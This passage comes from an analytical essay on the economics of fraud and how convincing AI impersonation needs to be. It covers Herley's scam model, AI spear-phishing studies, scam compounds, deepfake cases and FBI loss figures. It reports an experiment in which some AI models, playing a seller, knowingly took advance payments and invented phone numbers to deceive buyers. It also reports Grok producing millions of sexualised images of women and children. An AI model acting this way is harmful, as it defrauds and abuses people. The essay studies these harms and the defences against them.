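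*Fraudulent Advertising Susceptibility* (McAlvanah, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), an experiment for the US Federal Trade Commission, avoided some of these problems by showing people believable and unbelievable adverts for the same products. The 254 participants, mostly students, rated adverts such as one for a pill that guaranteed weight loss. Their consumer literacy, numeracy, impulsivity, overconfidence and scepticism were related to how credible they found the unbelievable adverts. An outlandish offer can therefore sort people by lasting traits, and the link with overconfidence fits Ottenheimer's description of the victims. However, people who believe an advert may not pay for what it offers.

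Scammers' behaviour provides some evidence that they care about wasted effort. Robinson and Edwards (2024), in *Fraudsters target the elderly*, had automated characters answer real scam emails and counted how often 296 scammers wrote back. The character of a kind elderly woman received 5.5 replies on average, compared with 4.0 for a control with no particular personality and 3.6 for a rude middle-aged man. The difference between the woman and the control was modest (p = .027) and might not remain significant after correcting for the testing of four characters. Most conversations were short, which Robinson and Edwards think may mean that many scammers decided the characters weren't worth pursuing.

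Herley assumed that a scammer pursues almost everyone who replies, so the wording of the first email is the main chance to sort them. If scammers can instead recognise and drop poor prospects after a few messages, they lose much less by attracting them, so the first email matters less than he supposed and can be more believable. Scammers would still waste effort on people who seem keen for weeks and then change their minds.

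Research by Britain's Office of Fair Trading also complicates the idea that scammers are implausible on purpose. The office found that appeals to trust and authority were among the techniques scams used most consistently, including cues that make an offer look as if it comes from an official institution or an established business. Nigerian emails often do this too, by introducing a lawyer or an official, but they combine it with a fortune that few people would believe in. The evidence as a whole makes it plausible that a far-fetched story improves the quality of replies, but it doesn't establish that scammers write such stories for that reason, or that the stories earn more than more believable ones would.

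### Using false positives against fraudsters

If Herley's model is right, we could also defend against fraud by supplying decoys who reply to fraudsters but never pay. In the hypothetical campaign above, 2,800 decoys who each wasted $20 worth of the fraudster's time would wipe out the whole $56,000 profit. Volunteers known as scambaiters already do this for fun, and AI agents could now do it on a large scale.

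*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a contest between scammers and such agents. On average, the scammers began losing money when the share of decoys among their contacts reached somewhere between 55% and 60%. That threshold depends on the costs and gains the researchers assumed, so it isn't a forecast. The simulated scammers also became warier as decoys multiplied, abandoning under 1% of conversations when 5% of contacts were decoys and 78% of conversations when 80% of contacts were. Over most of that range, however, they still got money from about half of the real victims they met, so decoys protected people mainly by making scamming unprofitable overall.

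Such a defence depends on scammers mistaking the decoy for a human victim for long enough to waste a significant amount of their time. It can work even if the public can't recognise fakes.

### Frauds that need a convincing lure

The model's conclusion depends on responses taking the fraudster a lot of work, and in many frauds they don't. In one-click phishing, the email leads to a fake login page where the victim types in a password. Someone who opens the page, becomes suspicious and leaves has created practically no work for the fraudster. Emptying an account takes work, but the fraudster does it only after someone has handed over their details. With C close to zero for doubters, contacting everybody is profitable, and the email should convince as many people as possible.

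A popular version of Herley's argument overlooks this difference. The University of St Andrews' *The clever reason scammers can't spell* (2019) cites him to explain spelling mistakes in phishing emails. Business Insider's *There's A Reason Nigerian Scammers Are So Obvious In Their Emails*, which summarises a book by Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, calls typos a key part of the Nigerian scam. Herley's paper doesn't mention spelling mistakes and treats the scammers' command of English as evidence of their skill. *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020) lists spelling and formatting errors among the features that can help or hinder a phishing email. In an email that imitates a bank, an error drives away people who might have entered their password and saves the fraudster no work.

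The model is also of little use to a fraudster who wants one particular person, such as the employee who can approve a company's payments. The fraudster has already chosen the target, so there is no crowd to sort. Herley's formula then reduces to going ahead if the chance of success times G is greater than the chance of failure times C. A more convincing imitation raises the chance of success, and putting the target off early achieves nothing. Jakobsson and Yen cite earlier research in which targeted phishing succeeded more than 75% of the time, compared with around 1% for untargeted phishing.

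An emergency call in a relative's cloned voice is closer to phishing than to a Nigerian email, even though it involves conversation. The fraudster asks for money in the first call, and a parent who doesn't believe it can hang up within a minute. An unconvincing voice would therefore save the fraudster very little time, and it might lose them a lot of money from parents who would otherwise have paid.

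Romance-baiting seems to fit the model best, since each target takes weeks of work. Yet the scripts behind Gressel and colleagues' study opened with small talk rather than a fantastic story. A friendly message from a stranger can still filter targets to some extent, because people who are busy, wary or content with the company they have are less likely to answer.

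## What changes when AI makes each conversation with a target cheap?

Herley's case for an unconvincing lure depends on each conversation taking the scammer a lot of labour. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued that scams are limited less by the number of replies than by the labour of persuading those who reply to send money, which can take weeks or months. They predicted that with a language model, one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of these conversations at once, in any language. They thought this was a greater danger than more effective phishing emails, which people were then testing by comparing ChatGPT's emails with ordinary spam.

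They also expected scams to reach a different kind of victim, because far more people will fall for a subtle, adaptable scammer than will believe a king of Nigeria wants to give them a fortune. The models' tendency to confidently make things up, a problem in most work, would help a scammer who has to answer whatever a target asks. The article gives no figures, but Herley's formula can be used to estimate some.

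### The fraudster's sums when talk is cheap

The table shows a fraudster's best strategy against a population of one million, of whom 1 in 100 is a viable target yielding $90, when a fruitless conversation costs $10, one-eleventh of that, or 10 cents. The fraudster sorts people as well as the one in Herley's main example. For simplicity, the yield stays at $90, although cheaper conversations would raise it slightly.

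| | $10 per fruitless conversation | 91 cents | 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain divided by cost (G/C) | 9 | 99 | 900 |
| Viable targets pursued, out of 10,000 | 3,400 | 8,180 | 9,830 |
| Other people pursued, out of 990,000 | 12,870 | 180,180 | about 616,000 |
| Lowest chance of success worth pursuing | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Profit at the best cut-off | about $177,000 | about $572,000 | about $823,000 |
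| Profit from pursuing everybody | −$9,000,000 | $0 | $801,000 |

The elevenfold fall in cost gives the fraudster 2.4 times as many victims, while 14 times as many people go through a conversation without paying. At $10, the fraudster can't afford to pursue anyone with less than a 10% chance of paying, which rules out two-thirds of the viable targets, but at 10 cents almost anyone is worth pursuing.

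The last two rows show why an implausible lure loses most of its purpose. At $10 a conversation, sorting people turns a loss of $9 million into a profit. At 10 cents, it adds only about $22,000 to a profit of $801,000. In the email campaign imagined in the previous section, the believable email would now make a profit of $118,000 and the far-fetched one about $60,000.

Cheap conversation also makes it possible to profit from a poor imitation. Suppose the 10-cent AI persuades only a quarter of the viable targets a human fraudster would have persuaded, because the others notice something odd. It would still earn about $173,000 from about 2,300 victims, nearly as much as the human made from 3,400 at $10 a conversation. If the AI improved, profit would rise roughly in proportion to the share of targets it persuaded, with no sudden jump as it approached perfection. This supports the first-glance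 view, although the fraudster would still have a strong incentive to improve the AI.

With AI, scammers can also afford elaborate deceptions. In the podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, a software engineer, describes a con in which a fake company takes a programmer through several job interviews to steal an email login. The con doesn't require AI, but building the website, conducting the interviews and reading the victim's email afterwards used to cost too much to be worthwhile against an ordinary person. Goregaokar thinks people should no longer feel safe just because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince scam.

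The host, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and fraud, points out that a generic voice is often good enough. An employee may know only that the chief executive is a man in his forties from New England, and software can produce a voice like that for pennies. A close colleague would be harder to fool, but the fraudster can choose to call someone who knows the executive less well.

These calculations assume that only one fraudster is targeting the million people. If many fraudsters could hold conversations just as cheaply, they would compete for the same victims, and people who had already been through several failed attempts might become harder to persuade.

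### Automated spear phishing

AI can also save labour on spear phishing attacks, in which the first message is tailored to one particular reader. Heiding, Lermen, Schneier and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI does this in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. They then measured whether people clicked a link.

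| Email | Share who clicked | Work per email |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam (control) | 12% | not measured |
| Written by human experts | 54% | about 34 minutes if researched and written individually |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | none, at a cost of about 4 cents |
| AI with a human checking and editing | 56% | under 3 minutes |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, built a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. About 40% of people in the two AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email more.

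The AI's advantage over ordinary spam is too large to be chance, but its match with human experts is less certain. With about 25 people in each group, the true gap between the experts and the AI could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also had a different task. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a 2024 version of the study by Heiding and colleagues, reports that everyone in the expert group received the same email, which invited them to join a research project broad enough to interest most academics. By mistake, 11 of the 24 copies displayed the link in a different form, and 72% of their recipients clicked. Only about 5 of the other 13 people clicked, or 38%, so the experts' score may be partly due to luck.

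To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues used this expression:

expected revenue per email = payoff × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money

With a payoff of $136, a 54% chance of a click and a 2.35% chance that a click pays, an email brings in about $1.72 on average. If the fraudster's time is worth $2.25 an hour, the world average wage, the profit is $98 an hour with the AI and $1.20 with the human expert. The profit per email differs much less, at about $1.63 with the AI and 60 cents with the expert. Nearly all of the AI's advantage comes from sending 60 emails an hour instead of two.

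Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but the multiple depends heavily on assumptions. Nobody has good data on how often a click on a phishing link leads to money, so the researchers used conversion rates from legitimate online businesses, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. They estimate that building the tool costs $16,120. To recover that, a fraudster would have to target about 2,800 people at the highest conversion rate and nearly 46,000 at the lowest.

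They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes phishing look too profitable. The omission favours the AI most, because it produces many more clicks to deal with. If each payout took two hours of someone's work, the AI's profit would fall from $98 to about $38 an hour, while the expert's would hardly change. The AI's profit would still be many times the expert's, but the multiple would drop from about 80 to under 40.

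### Will AI models run a whole scam?

Schneier and Raghavan worried more about conversations than single emails. In November 2026, Squire, who made the previous section's estimate of 2.5 cents per payment, tested whether current models would conduct a whole scam when asked. Ten models played someone giving away garden furniture who wanted a delivery fee in advance. Squire gave them plain instructions and did not try to get around their safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded.

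Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third turn. The models playing the seller behaved differently. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused outright, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until the furniture arrived. Kimi K3 took the buyer's money in 99 conversations. In 133 conversations across all the models, the seller recognised that the arrangement looked like a scam and still took the money. One of these sellers reasoned that it did intend to deliver the furniture.

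The buyer's caution mattered much more than the seller's polish. The three easier buyers paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller played along, while the guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found again, paid in 21%. Some models persuaded the guarded buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer and got paid in all 16, although calling the number would have exposed the lie at once. Schneier and Raghavan had predicted something similar when they called the models' inventiveness an asset to scammers.

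No humans took part, so these rates don't measure how often real people would pay. Squire's instructions also told the buyers they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. The experiment is better evidence about willingness and cost. A scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent for each payment a buyer made to the four cheapest sellers. At $2.25 an hour, half a cent buys about eight seconds of human work.

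### Inside the scam compounds

The clearest evidence about real scams comes from Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold thousands of trafficked people in compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. Gressel and colleagues, who also ran the week-long chat experiment, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

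Researchers found that romance-baiting operations split the work into stages. Workers first contact large numbers of people, then spend weeks building trust with the promising ones, using scripts and detailed playbooks. Senior staff then take over to extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which consist of repetitive text conversations that a language model could handle. Other operations may divide the work differently.

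The workers also sort their targets, as Herley's model predicts, but they do it during the conversation. They ask about job, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. This supports the previous section's suggestion that a friendly opening can work even when labour is scarce, provided workers drop poor prospects quickly.

Gressel and colleagues began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to improve their tone, to translate, and to draft replies from the chat history. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to talk to several targets at once, but nobody reported a fully automated scam. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models.

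That explanation may already be out of date. Squire's conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, including both sides. Suppose a romance fraud costs a thousand times as much, or $15 per target, and only 1 target in 100 pays. The fraudster would then spend $1,500 on conversation for each victim, and victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gressel and colleagues. By this rough estimate, price is no longer a serious obstacle, and the compounds probably keep using people for other reasons. For example, they already have the workers, and a model's provider can close an account without warning.

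Investigations published in 2026 show that software increased the output of forced workers more than it replaced them. C4ADS, a non-profit that studies global security, worked with the Associated Press (AP) to examine software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used (*Deceptive by Design*, 2026). Companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models into the software. AP reports that it can translate between dozens of languages, generate replies automatically and monitor the workers. It also has legitimate uses. Scammers who bought it took in tens of millions of dollars, though nobody knows how much they would have made without it.

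ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), which carries AP's investigation, describes one of these workers. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in one month. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, which would come to only a few thousand a month, so the great majority of his targets probably received little more than an opening message.

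There is little sign so far that language models are ending the demand for forced labour, a possible benefit that Schneier and Raghavan had raised. Supervisors with electric batons still patrolled the desks where Koorimannil worked.

### Closing the deal and moving the money

Cheaper conversations help a fraudster only until another part of the operation becomes the bottleneck. This may be the final stage, when the victim hands over the money. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees consistently said that the compounds leave this stage to their most skilled staff, because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. These staff must improvise, read the victim's emotions carefully and control the fake investment site. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a similar division of work in tech-support scams, where on-call human scammers take over once someone responds to an automated lure.

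If AI brought 2.4 times as many people to the final stage, as in the second column of the table, the compounds would need 2.4 times as many of these specialists or have to focus on the richest targets. Total losses might therefore grow more slowly than the number of conversations. This limit may not last, since Squire's sellers closed their own deals, although $70 for delivery is much easier to get than someone's savings.

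Moving the money is harder to automate. McKenzie explains that banks have to look for illegal transfers and try to make criminals identify themselves or an accomplice. Scammers therefore turn to gift cards, cryptocurrency and mule accounts, which belong to people who receive stolen money and pass it on. A language model can't create a bank account by talking to more victims, but it may be able to recruit mules. Satyam and colleagues note that scammers often find them through fake job offers and romance scams, which also rely on conversation.

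If bank accounts are scarce, the quality of an imitation may matter more. A fraudster who can make only a limited number of transfers before the bank closes an account will want each one to be large, and so will prefer wealthy victims and need an imitation good enough to keep their trust. People who hold the threshold view could reasonably expect fraudsters to use their most convincing impersonations where the payments are largest.

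### Filters and account bans

Messages also have to reach their targets. When Heiding and colleagues first tried to send ordinary spam to their control group, many email programs blocked it, and the researchers had to keep toning it down. AI can also be used to filter messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. It caught all the personalised AI-written emails, including those that had persuaded more than half of their recipients to click. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. A rate that high would make a filter unusable in an inbox where nearly every email is genuine.

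Content filters do much worse with friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used filters, and none flagged any of the dialogues. The text may contain nothing objectionable until someone mentions an investment.

Model providers can also close scammers' accounts. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance, investment and fake-police scams run from Poipet in Cambodia. Bans make scams harder to run, but scammers can switch to models whose weights anyone can download, which no provider can withdraw. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI scam operations*, OpenAI estimates that people also use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month.

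### Automated fake victims

Decoys that waste fraudsters' time are less effective when conversation is cheap. In the previous section's example, 2,800 decoys could wipe out a $56,000 profit because each wasted $20 worth of work. If an AI holds the fraudster's side of each conversation for 10 cents, wiping out the same profit would take 560,000 decoys.

Decoys can hurt scammers more by finding out where the money goes. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analyses five months of data from a system in which ChatGPT wrote to real scammers while posing as a victim, with a person reviewing each message. The system contacted 2,638 addresses, and 1,285 replied. In about 32% of those conversations, the scammer revealed payment details such as a bank account number, which the operators passed on to financial institutions. About half of the addresses that didn't reply had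 already stopped working, so scammers also seem to lose email accounts quickly.

In Satyam and colleagues' simulation, which draws on this system's results, cheaper conversation left scammers' total earnings almost unchanged. Each campaign began with 50 mule accounts, and the scammers lost one whenever a decoy obtained its details. When the cost of conversation fell to an eighth, scammers earned 37% more per conversation. But they also stayed longer with decoys and gave away their accounts sooner, so the campaign ended after 543 conversations instead of 758.

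In the simulation, when scammers spread out over eight times as many contacts and the number of decoys stayed the same, their total earnings rose about sevenfold, because they met fewer decoys and more real victims before their accounts ran out. The simulation exaggerates the effect of decoys in some ways, since about 30% of contacts are fake at the start and scammers can never replace a lost account. It also leaves out accounts that banks close after real victims complain. Even so, it suggests that defenders would have to add decoys about as fast as AI lets scammers add targets.

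The decoys also have to pass as human victims. In the simulation, they obtained account details in 23% of conversations at the starting settings. This fell to about 2% when scammers became perfect at spotting the differences between decoys and victims, and rose to 52% when the decoys behaved much more like real victims. When both sides improved substantially, it was 37%. Like their victims, scammers who rely on AI to hold their conversations have to decide whether the person replying is real.

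## How convincing did the imitation have to be in real cases?

Victims of real frauds have more to lose than people in an experiment, so real cases are a useful check on the evidence so far. But a successful fake shows only that its quality was sufficient. We need to compare it with crude fakes and with frauds that used no AI to find out whether a worse one might have worked too. The AI cases below begin with images that could cause harm even if nobody believed them and end with fakes that had to stay convincing throughout a meeting.

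### Harm without belief

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. It posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children is less certain than the total because it was extrapolated from 101 images in a sample of 20,000.

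Viewers could tell that a chatbot had made the pictures, because they were posted under its name. No authenticity check would have protected the women, since nobody was presenting the pictures as genuine. Strictly speaking, such images aren't impersonations, and people who hold the threshold view could fairly exclude them. But sexual deepfakes often reach people who don't know where they came from.

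*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 Australian victims, in which the two kinds of harm occurred together. The victims knew that the images were false, yet they described anxiety, depression, shame and withdrawal from other people. For some, a threat to make or share an image was enough to cause harm. Other harms depended on someone believing the images might be real. Someone had put sexual deepfakes of one woman on a fake OnlyFans page, and one of her managers followed it. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". One perpetrator sent a woman the images he had made of her and told her nobody else would know whether they were real.

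The manager had no reason to inspect the pictures, so they only had to look real at a glance. Several victims said they didn't know how to prove to the police or an employer that an image was false, and better fakes would make that harder. Realism therefore adds to the harm, but much of the harm occurs even when the fakes are less realistic. The interviews are good evidence of which kinds of harm occur, but they can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with this experience.

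The public seems to judge sexual deepfakes in much the same way. Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed American adults for *Deepfake Privacy* and found that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make it seem less wrong, although labels did have that effect for most other kinds of deepfake. James Ravi Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, goes further and argues that a deepfake can wrong someone even if it causes no harm.

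### Influence despite a warning

Even when a deepfake is meant to serve as evidence, people who recognise it as fake can still be influenced by it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with a total of 673 people. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some of them first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

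In the second experiment, 87% of those who watched the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 47% of those who had read the warning and 10% of the control group. The warning therefore removed only about half of the video's influence. In the third experiment, which used a different story and a newer kind of deepfake, the warning lowered the share from 88% to 56%.

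Some warned participants didn't believe the warning, but 45% to 54% of those who agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to reach a guilty verdict. The fakes were also imperfect. In the second experiment, 28 of the 34 people who read the specific warning thought the video was fake, and 20 of those 28 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect.

The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. The official was fictional and participants had almost no other information, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The warned groups' answers also averaged only around "maybe yes".

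*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. The deepfake showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Even a warning combined with an introduction mentioning the witness's fraud convictions only roughly halved the video's influence. British participants also found the witness more credible with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because flaws are easier to hear in a familiar accent. If so, the less noticeable fake did more damage, but the accent made far less difference than the warning.

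The influence may not last. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think political deepfakes were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Within a week, however, viewers' bad feeling toward the politicians had largely faded on its own.

### A picture that moved the market

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared a picture of black smoke rising beside a building that they said was the Pentagon. Some had paid for verification marks, and one posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by at most about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire service soon announced that there had been no explosion.

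A careful look was enough to tell that the picture of a Pentagon explosion was fake. The building didn't match the Pentagon, and a fence merged into the crowd barriers in front of it. The lack of other pictures was also a clue, since many people would have witnessed an explosion there. Experts concluded from the visual flaws that software had probably generated the picture, but nobody has publicly identified who made it.

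A 0.3% fall in an index then worth roughly $35 trillion is about $100 billion, though the index recovered nearly all of it almost at once. People who sold during those few minutes had lasting losses, and the buyers gained what they lost. The timing suggests that the picture caused the dip but doesn't prove it, because share prices often move this much for no obvious reason.

An earlier hoax suggests that the picture may not have mattered much. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's trusted Twitter account and posted one sentence, without an image, about explosions at the White House. The same index fell by nearly 1%, about three times as far as in the hoax with the picture, and recovered within minutes.

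### One phone call

In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Florida answered a call from someone who was crying and sounded like her daughter. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man who claimed to be a lawyer then took over and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail, and a driver came to collect it. Brightwell later told a local television station that nobody could have convinced her it wasn't her daughter. Her family learned the truth when they reached her daughter at work.

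The supposed daughter had to be convincing for only a few sentences, spoken through tears. The lawyer did the rest of the talking, and Brightwell didn't know what he should sound like. The family believed that software had cloned the daughter's voice, but the published accounts mention no recording that an expert could test. Few family-emergency calls can be tested this way, because people seldom record them.

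In February 2025, scammers used an imitation of the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask some of the country's richest businesspeople for money to free kidnapped journalists. They promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze. A call to the ministry would have exposed the fraud. Press reports described the voice as an AI clone, but it could also have been a skilled mimic.

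In July 2024, a caller with the voice and southern Italian accent of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked another Ferrari executive for help with a confidential deal. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The cloned voice was good enough to keep the conversation going, but a more natural one wouldn't have helped the caller answer the question.

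Criminals can also give victims less time to examine a fake instead of making it more convincing. In December 2025, American investigators warned about virtual kidnappings, in which criminals falsely claim to be holding someone's relative and send altered photographs as proof. The pictures may lack the relative's tattoos or scars, but some criminals send them as messages that soon disappear, so the family has little time to notice such mistakes.

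Reported losses from such calls are modest. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of just over $5 million in losses from "distress" scams in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It isn't clear whether that figure covers only calls in which the victim suspected a cloned voice.

### One meeting

The best-known case of AI impersonation began in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee received a request for a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected phishing. The fraudsters then arranged a video meeting at which the financial officer and several other colleagues seemed to be present, and the employee's doubts went away. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in total, and discovered the fraud around a week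 later by checking with head office.

AI was certainly involved, since Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had prepared the video before the meeting from public footage. The people on screen asked the employee for a self-introduction but otherwise gave orders without really conversing. The call then ended abruptly, and further instructions came by message.

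This case gives some support to both views. The video reassured somebody who was still suspicious after the first message, so a more convincing imitation probably made a difference of $25 million. But the fake colleagues were far from fully indistinguishable from real ones, because a recording can't answer even a simple question about last week's work. Nobody asked them anything, and seeing several familiar faces may have discouraged questions, because each one made the others seem more genuine.

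In a similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company joined a Zoom call with what looked like the chief executive and other managers, then transferred about $499,000. The director became suspicious when the criminals asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. As in the Arup case, the fake went unnoticed during the meeting, and the fraud ended because of a doubt about the money.

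Employers also meet impostors in online job interviews. Complaints to the FBI describe applicants whose lips don't quite match their words, or who can be heard coughing or sneezing when the video doesn't show it. The impostors generally appear to want access to private computer networks, so these interviews don't seem to cause large direct losses.

### The same frauds without AI

Fraudsters used almost the same story ten years before the calls in Crosetto's voice. Between 2015 and 2017, they posed as France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people to help pay ransoms for hostages. For video calls, one of them wore a silicone mask and sat in a copy of a minister's office. The disguise would have been obvious in good light, but the lighting was poor and the connection was bad. Most targets refused, but a few paid, losing more than €50 million in total, about twice what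 Arup lost.

Family-emergency calls also worked long before voice cloning improved them. In March 2025, prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians over a scheme that allegedly took more than $21 million from elderly Americans in over 40 states. According to the prosecutors, callers in and around Montreal posed as grandchildren who needed bail money. A sobbing stranger can pass as a grandchild if the grandparent is frightened enough.

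Some of the largest losses per victim come from frauds in which the criminal doesn't imitate a particular person. The FBI received about 725 complaints in 2025 about schemes in which supposed officials or technicians persuade people to hand gold or cash to a courier. The victims reported losing $311.8 million, or about $430,000 each. Around 4,700 people and businesses lost $359.7 million to criminals who took over their accounts, often by posing as staff of a bank or other financial company. Some of these criminals may have used AI, but they didn't need to clone a voice that the victim knew.

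A fraud can also last for months without the victim examining the fakes closely. From 2023 to 2024, a French woman believed she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt and sent fraudsters about €830,000, supposedly for his cancer treatment. They had sent her AI-made pictures of him in a hospital bed. The pictures were so unconvincing that many people mocked her when her story aired on French television in January 2025. She began to doubt the relationship after seeing press photographs of Pitt with his girlfriend. The pictures fooled someone who already trusted the sender, just as simple excuses reassured the participants in the week-long chat study.

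Experiments also suggest that deepfakes have no great advantage over older kinds of deception. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), cited by Spearing and colleagues, found that political deepfakes were about as credible as other fake media. According to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, Gillian Murphy, who led a study of whether deepfakes can create false memories, said the results did not point to a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with existing methods. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* points out that much of the writing on what deepfakes might do to society is still speculation.

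However, crude fakes can fail because they are crude. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky call it a near miss and attribute its failure largely to its poor quality. Zelensky could also deny it at once, and many people were watching. A better video might have deceived some soldiers for an hour or two, which could matter a great deal in a war. The threshold view fits public fakes like this one better than it fits private calls.

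### The totals

For 2025, the FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. Complaints of all kinds numbered 1,008,597, with losses of $20.9 billion. The table compares the main types of fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks a company for a payment.

| Type of fraud | Complaints that mention AI | Share of all complaints of this type | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share of all losses of this type |
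|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergency | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

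Business email compromise and government impersonation, two of the types that depend most on posing as someone else, have some of the lowest shares. Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of all losses linked to AI. The breakdown is incomplete because the types the FBI lists account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

AI's true share may be much larger than these totals show, because someone who has spent weeks exchanging messages with a supposed investor has no way to know whether a language model wrote them. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. But the gap by itself doesn't demonstrate this, since it would look the same if most of these criminals used no AI.

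Better evidence comes from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where workers seem to use ChatGPT every day. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal groups of this kind. If language models played some part in even half of those losses, that would be $3.6 billion, four times the official figure for all AI-related losses.

The other reading is that most fraud still works without AI. Both readings can be true, because a worker who uses ChatGPT to translate a message has used AI but might have deceived the victim anyway with a human translator. To measure how much fraud depends on AI, the totals would need to count only frauds that would have failed without it, and nobody can determine that from a complaint form. The second reading matters more to how convincing an imitation must be, because criminals took billions of dollars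 by email and telephone before they had convincing fakes, and many probably still defraud people without them.

The official figure could also be too high, because a complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI. Somebody who lost money to a fake scheme that promised profits from AI trading software would presumably qualify, even if the scammers used no AI. This could explain part of investment fraud's large share, although the FBI doesn't say how many complaints are of this kind.

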